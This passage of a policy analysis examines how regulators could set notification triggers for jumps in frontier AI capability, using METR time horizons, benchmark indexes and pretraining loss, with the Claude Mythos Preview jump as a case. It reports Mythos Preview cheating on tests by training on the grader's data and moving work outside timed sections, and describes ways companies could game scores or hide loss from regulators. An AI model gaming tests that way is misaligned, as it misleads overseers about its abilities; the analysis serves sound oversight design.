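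A second complaint is that length stands in for several kinds of difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* criticises ranking tasks by human time. In METR's set, the longer tasks also demand more expertise. Anyone can look up a fact in a minute, but few people can write code for graphics chips at all. A model's horizon might therefore grow by hours because it learned a specialism, even if it got no better at sustained work. METR answers that the horizon measures difficulty, whatever the cause, and that human time predicts difficulty well. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of human time and models' average success. That supports using length to rank tasks within this set, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the knowledge a task requires and how much from the persistence.

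The hours also depend on whose time METR counts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the sample of human testers is small and biased. METR accepts that its testers are slower than people who know a project well. On a small set of real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At those ratios, a contractor's 40-hour week is about two to eight hours of work for a company's own engineers, so a "working week" trigger could lead the public to overestimate what the model had done.

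The hardest objection to answer is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks the result, while much real work has neither. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or a changing environment. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. METR later found that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

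In its defence, METR notes that models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. If that pattern holds for even messier work, a change or rate trigger could still detect a jump, even though the hours overstate what the model can do in an office. The paper includes no tasks as messy as real research, so it does not show whether the pattern holds there.

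### Training for the test and choosing when to take it

A project can raise its score by training on tasks similar to METR's. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that then separated the best models, and most involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning. A company could buy thousands of similar exercises from data suppliers, and one or two more successes would noticeably lengthen its model's horizon. It might do this without intending to raise its score, because customers want those skills. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which prevents models from memorising the answers but not from practising on the same type of problem.

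A project could instead submit an early version for testing, either to avoid notice or innocently. Barry points out that METR's figure for Mythos Preview came from an early checkpoint that seems notably less capable than the model Anthropic launched on 7 April. The launched version might have doubled Opus 4.6's horizon and set off the change trigger, but METR's chart has no figure for it. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring projects to test the strongest version in internal use, and to test again whenever staff switch to a better one.

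Testing takes METR at least one to two weeks, because people have to check suspicious runs and repeat the ones that failed for technical reasons. That would fit a 30-day deadline, but to meet the EU's two-week deadline, the project would have to give METR access before the two weeks began. METR also tests only some models. Its chart has no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns against treating the list as a complete record of the most capable systems.

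METR publishes a horizon only once the model is public, so the chart currently gives no warning about unreleased models. Even when METR had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on non-public information. A law would have to give the tester a right to publish the horizon. Rivals would then learn roughly how far ahead the project was, but not how it had got there.

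## Benchmark scores and the Claude Mythos Preview jump

METR's time horizon becomes unreliable once models can finish nearly all of its tasks, and ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be ranked by it. The next model can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is, so a notification trigger that required a 5-point gain could never be met again.

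Benchmarks also give conflicting results long before they saturate. The table compares Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, with its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 and the better of two rival models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *System Card*, a post by be7a on the forum Hacker News, collected the scores from Anthropic's report on the model.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Best rival | Mythos Preview |
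|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.3% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 53.4% | 57.7% | 77.8% |
| USAMO (US mathematics olympiad) | 42.3% | 95.2% | 97.6% |

A change trigger set at a 20-percentage-point gain over the company's previous best would fire on the software and olympiad results but not on the science questions. If the rule compared the model with the best rival instead, only the software result would trigger it. A project that could choose its benchmark could therefore largely decide whether it had to give notice.

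### Combining benchmarks into one index

Ho and colleagues deal with saturation by combining many benchmarks through a method similar to item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who answered different questions. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope describes how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. It is steep when the questions are about equally hard.

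In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 2, and each model is one unit of ability better than the last.

| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 1) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.5 | 73% | 5% |
| Y | 2.5 | 95% | 27% |
| Z | 3.5 | 99% | 73% |

Going from Y to Z adds 4 points on the easy benchmark and 46 on the hard one, although ability improves by the same amount as from X to Y. The index also works when some results are missing. If nobody had tested Z on the easy benchmark, its score on the hard one would still be enough to place it on the scale, because X and Y have scores on both.

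The abilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so a computer adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The scale has no natural zero, since adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged, and its unit is also arbitrary. They therefore set one older benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1.

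A model's index score does not capture all of its strengths and weaknesses. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The index still explains about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, as measured by METR.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could detect a jump in the pace of progress. They fitted two straight lines to simulated scores, one before a breakpoint and one after, and compared the slopes. With moderate noise, and when every developer sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. They recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation.

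### Epoch's index and Anthropic's version

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this work, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. The index uses public results and Epoch's own tests, so outsiders can recalculate it.

Anthropic began using its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), with Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its abilities and risks, describes a dataset of about 300 models, mostly from Epoch, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and few benchmarks appear in both the internal and the external data, so the two are weakly linked. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing its scores with Epoch's, since a 155 on one index may not represent the same ability as a 155 on the other.

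The two indexes may also reward different skills. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of the difference, but guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. Anthropic's mix may be more relevant to a trigger concerned with automated AI research, but nobody outside the company can recalculate the result.

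An index delays saturation but does not prevent it. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so it had few results with which to measure the model's ability precisely. Almost every model fails new, hard benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

### The 42 days before the announcement

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before giving staff wide access, because it wanted to be sure the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026.

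Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The company gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive cybersecurity, because the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. By then, the public had gone 42 days without notice, apart from leaks.

On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone and conceded that it was weaker than Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). On 9 June it released the first Mythos-class model for general use, in two configurations called Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By then Anthropic's staff had been working with a model of that class for 105 days.

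Anthropic's April announcement included a system card, the first it had published for a model it was not selling generally. The card contained benchmark scores, the AECI trend, a staff survey and examples of the model's mistakes. Anthropic did not disclose which research advances had produced the jump, because it considered those details sensitive.

No rule required public notice during the 42 days. Anthropic's policy called for a published discussion when the company *released* a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. Its 30-day promise about internal models, in the version described earlier, depends on a finding of significantly greater risk. Anthropic concluded in April that catastrophic risks remained low, although it thought the risk from misaligned models was higher than before. California's law required nothing public until 7 April, when partners began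 using the model for real work. It probably required a transparency report then, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations.

### Whether a trigger would have fired

Anthropic applied a version of Ho and colleagues' test to its own models. It included only models that had set a new high on the AECI, and tried each of the three models preceding Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The system card gives the range of results, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the card, lists the slopes for each breakpoint.

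| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio | Rate trigger: at least 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | fires |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | silent |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | fires |

A rate trigger set at twice the trend would therefore have fired for two of the three comparison windows. The September breakpoint only just qualified, and would not have counted if the rule had required *more than* twice the trend. The ratio also does not fall steadily as the window gets longer.

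The highest ratio depends on only two models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 61 days before it announced Mythos Preview. At 4.28 times the earlier pace, those two months contained about 8.6 months of ordinary progress, while Todd estimated about six. In figures from later in April, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rose 13.6 points a year. If Opus 4.6 was on that line, the new model gained about 8 points, or seven months of progress.

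Even a gain of 8 points is uncertain. Anthropic describes the error bars for Mythos Preview as quite large, and those it later published for Mythos 5 extended about 4 points either way. If Mythos Preview's true score were 4 points lower, the gain would be 4 points in 61 days, or 24 points a year. That is less than twice the old trend, so it would not set off the trigger. Anthropic found the ratio fairly stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models, but still named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

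The trigger could have fired as early as 24 February if the version staff received was about as good as the final one and Anthropic tested it that day. A 14-day deadline would then have required public notice by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. A 30-day deadline would have required notice only 12 days before the announcement, and a 60-day deadline would have fallen after it, on 25 April.

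The rule would also have to date every model the same way. Opus 4.6 came out 19 days before staff began using Mythos Preview. Counting from its release to that first internal use would turn a gain of 8 points into a rate of more than 150 points a year. The ratio would then be about ten, mostly because of the mismatch in dates.

A change trigger avoids this problem. Set at 5 points above the company's previous best score, it would have fired on the central estimate, regardless of the breakpoint or the date. Error in the score could still have affected whether it fired.

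### Explanations for the jump

The ratios of 2.00 and 4.28 met the doubling requirement in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company did not treat the threshold as crossed, because it also requires that automated research plausibly be a large part of the cause. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that they had made the main advances without significant help from AI. It admitted that this was its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate publicly. A notification trigger could apply regardless of cause, in which case the public would have learned of the jump before any argument about its origin.

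The jump most likely came from Mythos Preview's size. The model cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times larger. A company that introduces a bigger class of model gets a one-off gain that it cannot repeat every two months. Opus 4.7 was a partial test of this explanation because it belonged to the smaller class but came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced. It was only about 1 point above the old trend, according to Anthropic's figures. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, saw this as further evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size.

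Results from later models mostly support the same reading. In July Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 had also stayed on the old trend, while Opus 5 was the first of the smaller class to score above it. By September the company judged that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend upwards once, without making later progress faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives that model a score of 162.0 and Mythos 5, released 84 days earlier, 159.5. This is a gain of about 11 points a year, slightly below the old rate, though the two scores' error ranges mostly overlap.

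METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also thought the model was roughly on trend. But the model solved too many of them for METR to establish an upper limit on its ability, and METR relied partly on information from Anthropic.

Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. In late 2025 Epoch AI scored Opus 4.5 at about 150 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154. The best score in Epoch's table had risen from 132 in May 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or about 15 points a year. Todd reports an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview on Epoch's scale. A rise from 154 to 161 by April would be about 18 points a year, only 1.25 times the earlier pace, so a trigger based on the whole field's rate of progress would not have fired. The estimate is converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it is not an independent check, and Todd had heard that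 it was slightly too high.

Anthropic's internal benchmarks may have exaggerated the jump if they favour skills the company had worked on. METR's results give some reason to suspect this. Based on the AECI, Todd expected a time horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%, but METR estimated about 17 and 3 hours for an early version. The later version was probably stronger, so the comparison does not show how much the index overstated the jump.

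Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Anthropic restricted access to the model because of this ability. A rule based only on a general index could have missed the advance, so a trigger needs separate scores for the most dangerous abilities as well as a general score.

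Whether the April jump would count as a false alarm depends on the trigger's purpose. If the trigger was meant to detect sustained acceleration in AI research, later results suggest the jump was a false alarm. If it was meant to tell the public that a company had a much more capable model, the notice would have been correct, even though the jump came only from a larger model.

### Ways to influence the index

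A project that calculates its own index can influence the result by choosing the benchmarks. It could leave out tests on which the new model has improved most, add easy ones that make the score less certain, or split one test into two. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that an index averages two benchmarks, one of which puts a model at 150 and the other at 160, for a result of 155. If the project divides the first benchmark into two similar halves, the average falls to about 153. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which comes from using overall benchmark scores instead of the answers to individual questions.

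In September Anthropic based its score for Mythos 5 on 97 benchmarks and its score for Mythos 5.1 on 46. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as dropping tests that no longer distinguish between recent models. Anthropic calculates its error ranges by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of its benchmarks. This shows how much the scores depend on which benchmarks from Anthropic's collection are used, but it cannot show whether the whole collection favours one kind of skill.

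Anthropic also recalculates every model's score whenever it updates the data. Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 in July to 159.5 in September, although the model had not changed. A level trigger at 160 would have required notice based on the July score but not the September one. The rule should therefore keep the benchmarks and their difficulties fixed between reviews, and require any new version of the score to be calculated alongside the old one for a while.

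Training for the tests raises scores without an equal gain in useful ability, which could cause a false alarm now and hide a real jump later. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1, the model did much better than earlier ones in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought Anthropic might have optimised its models' training specifically for similar tasks. The model was still below expert level in more open-ended research.

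Models can inflate scores by cheating. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained a forecasting program on it. In another, it moved work outside the timed part of a program. Anthropic excluded the affected attempts and had people check the best results. But under a notification rule, a company that searched less carefully for cheating would report higher scores than a competitor that searched more carefully.

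### Letting an outside body hold the tests

An outside body could prevent much of this by choosing the benchmarks, keeping some questions secret and calculating the score itself. It would also apply the same test to every project, which Anthropic cannot do with its index. Developers already give testers some of the necessary access. METR and Epoch tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. For Mythos 5.1, METR had access for ten working days and received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks.

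The body would need its own money. Google DeepMind paid for the study behind Epoch's index and employs two of its authors. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but a regulator could hardly let one regulated company fund the index used to decide when its competitors must give notice. The body would also need a steady supply of very hard questions. Many of the best benchmarks are internal to companies, which might refuse to share them because they reveal what the companies are trying to improve.

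Testing before release does not by itself give the public early notice. METR recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model. That was slightly longer than the public's wait for Mythos Preview. METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it. A rule meant to ensure early notice would have to count its deadline from the date the outside body obtained its result.

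An outside index would still produce false alarms. Requiring a second set of benchmarks to confirm the jump would reduce them. If each set falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time, and their errors were independent, both would do so only about 14% of the time. But requiring both to agree could have kept Mythos Preview secret, since Anthropic's index showed a jump and the estimate on Epoch's scale did not. It would be safer to let either set trigger a confidential report to the regulator, and to use the other to decide whether the public notice should claim a jump in one area, such as cybersecurity, or a broad advance.

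## Pretraining loss: the OpenAI and Anthropic figures of late 2026

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Unlike a benchmark index, it does not depend on which tests are included or require anyone to keep writing harder ones. Companies rarely publish it. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures for its models going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed using the measure to limit AI development. Anthropic replied in December, publishing its own curve and raising several reservations.

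### How developers calculate loss

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, developers look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text. In this invented example the text has three tokens.

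| Token | Probability from model A | −ln p | Probability from model B | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Loss (average) | | 1.07 | | 0.71 |

Model B predicts only the third token better, but this lowers its loss by a third, because the tokens a model predicts worst contribute most to the average.

Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Model A's perplexity is about 2.9, so each of its predictions is roughly as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

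Models cannot reach a loss of zero the way they can reach the top score on a benchmark, because they would have to predict every token with certainty. Nobody can foresee, for example, what name a programmer will give a variable. There must be a lowest achievable loss, but nobody knows what it is, and gains will shrink as models approach it.

A developer can also measure loss using only text that the model did not see in training, and can repeat the measurement throughout pretraining. It does not need a set of tasks, professionals to time or a grader that a model could cheat. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The figure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later.

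### OpenAI's figures and its proposed limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI measured 13 base models, meaning models after pretraining, on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

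These differences are larger than they look. A model with a loss of 0.91 gives the correct next token a probability of 40% on average (geometric mean), and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%. Pachocki thinks of a language model as a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. The model with a loss of 0.76 could store the same code in about a sixth less space than GPT-4.

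Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. The post therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning.

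OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. But Davidmanheim (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that several people at OpenAI soon told critics they were not making a specific proposal. The post calls for shared transparency standards, but it does not name anyone to judge whether a company has crossed a limit.

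### Using the same line as a notification trigger

Pachocki wants companies to stop at a threshold, whereas a notification trigger would let them cross it as long as they told someone. Suppose a rule requires a project to measure loss every week during pretraining and to notify the regulator within 14 days if the loss falls below 0.70. Suppose also that pretraining takes 100 days, reinforcement learning takes another 40, and the company releases the model on day 200.

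| Day | Event | Deadline for notice |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Loss falls below 0.70 | Day 94 |
| 140 | Finished model takes its first capability tests | Day 154, if the trigger were a benchmark score |
| 200 | Release | – |

The regulator would hear 46 days before the company had a finished model to use. No capability test can give such an early warning. But the notice could include little about the model's abilities, since nobody would have tried the model on real work.

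A level trigger at 0.70 would soon be out of date. OpenAI's loss has recently been falling by about 0.156 a year, so it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, and every flagship model after that would require a notice. A change trigger would last longer. If a project had to give notice whenever its loss was 0.05 below that of the last model it had reported, OpenAI would give notice about every four months at its current pace, compared with about every two years at its pace before 2026. Notices would therefore become more frequent when progress sped up, as the effective-compute checkpoints in the companies' earlier policies did.

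Pachocki concedes that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. They would learn more from a notice sent during training, because they would know that a large run was under way and going well. The regulator could receive the exact loss while the public learned only that the project had crossed the threshold.

### METR's analysis of the acceleration

OpenAI's graph shows pretraining loss falling much faster from early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures, with a break in February. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model that appears on the graph.

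The ratio ranges from about four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A rate trigger set at twice the old trend would have fired anywhere in that range. The uncertainty matters more for what the notice should say, since a fourfold speed-up and a tenfold one could lead readers to expect very different things.

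Techkoll also reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break at the same time. Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a research note on 5 December. Benchmark results depend on both the base model and how well the finished model uses a long answer to work through a problem. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from longer reasoning and its recent progress mostly from better base models, an index could rise steadily while loss changed pace. The researchers present this only as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

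The break may also be the end of an unusual delay. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated methods, and then used its existing computing power for a few larger runs. gw is not certain of this but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat".

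If gw is right, the recent pace should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Pachocki is less inclined to expect a pause and thinks a similar wave of fundamental pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. A notification trigger does not depend on who is right, because in either case OpenAI had base models far better than its previous ones. But the regulator should hesitate to tell the public that the new pace will continue.

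### Whether the break is an artefact of measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but accepts it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small.

One version of the criticism is that OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they could have become much better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Patel and Han (2026) faced the same problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which compared training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They judged that comparing loss on one fixed dataset would be unfair because the models had learned from different data, so they scored the models on simple benchmarks instead.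 At the small scale they tested, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data matters nearly that much at OpenAI, a change in its training mix could greatly affect the curve.

There is some evidence against this explanation. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. Losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and Ivanov's main result was about the same with each. But none of these models came from OpenAI. The correlations were also sometimes weaker for individual datasets, and OpenAI's own code is a single, rather specialised dataset.

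The other technical worry among critics is that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the file equally well. An uncorrected change would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the trend before 2026 look too flat, so the true speed-up would be less than sevenfold. It could not have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

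METR thinks Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so a quirk of OpenAI's code is less likely to explain all of the faster decline.

Cotra and colleagues note that more data would help. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute. If OpenAI's recent models lie on the line that its older models followed, the company has improved them mainly by using more compute. If they lie below it, its methods have improved. Losses on a second set of unseen text, such as recent web pages, would test Ord's worry more directly. A rule that relied on loss should require both the compute graph and the second set of losses, and should measure loss per character instead of per token.

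### Kaplan's reply: gains that loss does not show

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can adjust it, and a limit would push their work towards reinforcement learning.

The evidence for the first drawback is strong. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports Kaplan's examples, which compare the losses of OpenAI models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3. The table adds two possible change triggers. One fires when loss is at least 0.02 below the previous best, and the other when the AECI score is at least 5 points above the previous best.

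| Model, in order of release | Loss | AECI | Loss trigger | AECI trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | – | – |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | silent | fires |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | fires | silent |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | silent | fires |

The two triggers give different results for every model. OpenAI's o1 introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. This was one of the largest advances of the period, but the loss trigger would not have detected it, because neither the reinforcement learning nor the step-by-step reasoning reduces a model's loss.

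GPT-4.5 is harder to classify. It scored below o1, but it was a much better base model, and OpenAI could have gone on to give it the kind of training that had produced o1. A notice triggered by its loss would therefore have accurately reflected what OpenAI had the means to build, although it would have looked like a false alarm to anyone comparing finished models.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. A project that had to report only changes in loss could have gone most of that time without notifying the public.

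To estimate how much progress pretraining loss does not reflect, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress would have continued with loss held constant. A limit on loss could then at most halve the speed of progress, and a trigger based on loss would miss about half of the progress. Ivanov is not sure the result applies to the leading companies' private models, or to a world where a limit left reinforcement learning as the main way forward.

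In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn a current base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite a limit on pretraining loss. That jump in capability would be the most important one for the public to hear about, but a trigger based only on pretraining loss would miss it.

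### How a project could keep its loss high

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a developer can change the loss by choosing different training data or a different test format. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z. The model would give a probability of zero to every token containing a Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

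An infinite loss would be obvious, but a developer could easily raise the loss by a less noticeable amount. Suppose a model's loss is 0.69 and its developer trains it to give a probability of only 10^−20 to one token that makes up a thousandth of the test text. Each appearance of that token now adds about 46 to the total, which raises the average to about 0.74. The loss is then well above a threshold of 0.70, though the model is almost as useful as before. An auditor would find this immediately by looking at the loss token by token, but not by looking only at the average.

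Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and inspect the data. The auditors might also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Even then, some cases could be unclear without any deception. A company might, for good reasons, switch to a tokenizer that made the numbers hard to compare, or train its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words. The next-token loss would then no longer describe what the model had learned.

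Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, but considers a base model's loss harder to game than most alternatives. Both can be right, because a company is unlikely to improve its loss figure by accident, as it might improve a benchmark score by training on similar tasks, but it could deliberately mislead a regulator unless somebody checked.

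A notification threshold gives a company much less reason to sabotage a measurement, and risk being caught, than a limit does. A company that crosses a limit has to stop training better models, possibly for many months, while one that crosses a notification threshold only has to send a notice.

### Overhang and other problems specific to limits

The main drawback of a limit, according to Larsen and colleagues, is overhang, which is progress that accumulates unused and can be released quickly when the limit ends. A limit on loss would stop companies from training better base models, but their researchers would keep discovering better methods. If the limit held OpenAI's loss at 0.76 for a year while its research advanced at the recent pace of 0.156 a year, the first model trained after the limit ended could have a loss of about 0.60. It would skip the range from 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki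 expects transformative capabilities, and nobody would have had an intermediate model to study.

A competitor that had not accepted the limit could also get the unused methods through theft or a leak. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on training methods as well. They point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. If companies moved computing power away from research, they could later move it back, and if they delayed releases, they would build up a stock of unreleased models. They still support a limit on loss even without further restrictions, because the extra time is worth having unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay did good. In some cases, the limit might also end gradually or never end.

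A duty to notify creates almost no overhang, because the project can keep training. At most, a company might delay a training run for a few weeks to avoid announcing it at an awkward time.

Kaplan's third drawback is also much less serious for a notice requirement. Under a limit, a company could keep improving its models only through reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes has alignment problems of its own. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score, including cheating that the grader misses. A company that only had to send a notice would have no strong reason to change how it trained its models.

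Loss figures are also hard to compare between companies, which is a problem mainly for limits. Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. Davidmanheim warns that a single limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to it than they were. Each company also uses its own test data and software, and according to oaoage only the slopes of the two published curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. A change or rate trigger can work without one, since it compares each project with its own earlier models.

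Stein-Perlman also objects that nobody knows how to obtain strong evidence that it is safe to resume development after a pause. Lifting a limit requires knowing how to do this, but telling the public that a model has crossed a threshold does not.

Two objections remain for both kinds of rule. Pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, and companies could game it. A limit based on a measure that misses half of progress might still be useful because it would slow the other half. A notification trigger based on the same measure could falsely reassure people, because the public might take the absence of a notice to mean that nothing important had happened when a company had greatly improved an old base model through reinforcement learning. Loss is better suited to providing an additional early warning than to replacing tests of the finished model.

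### Several measures, and outsiders who can check them

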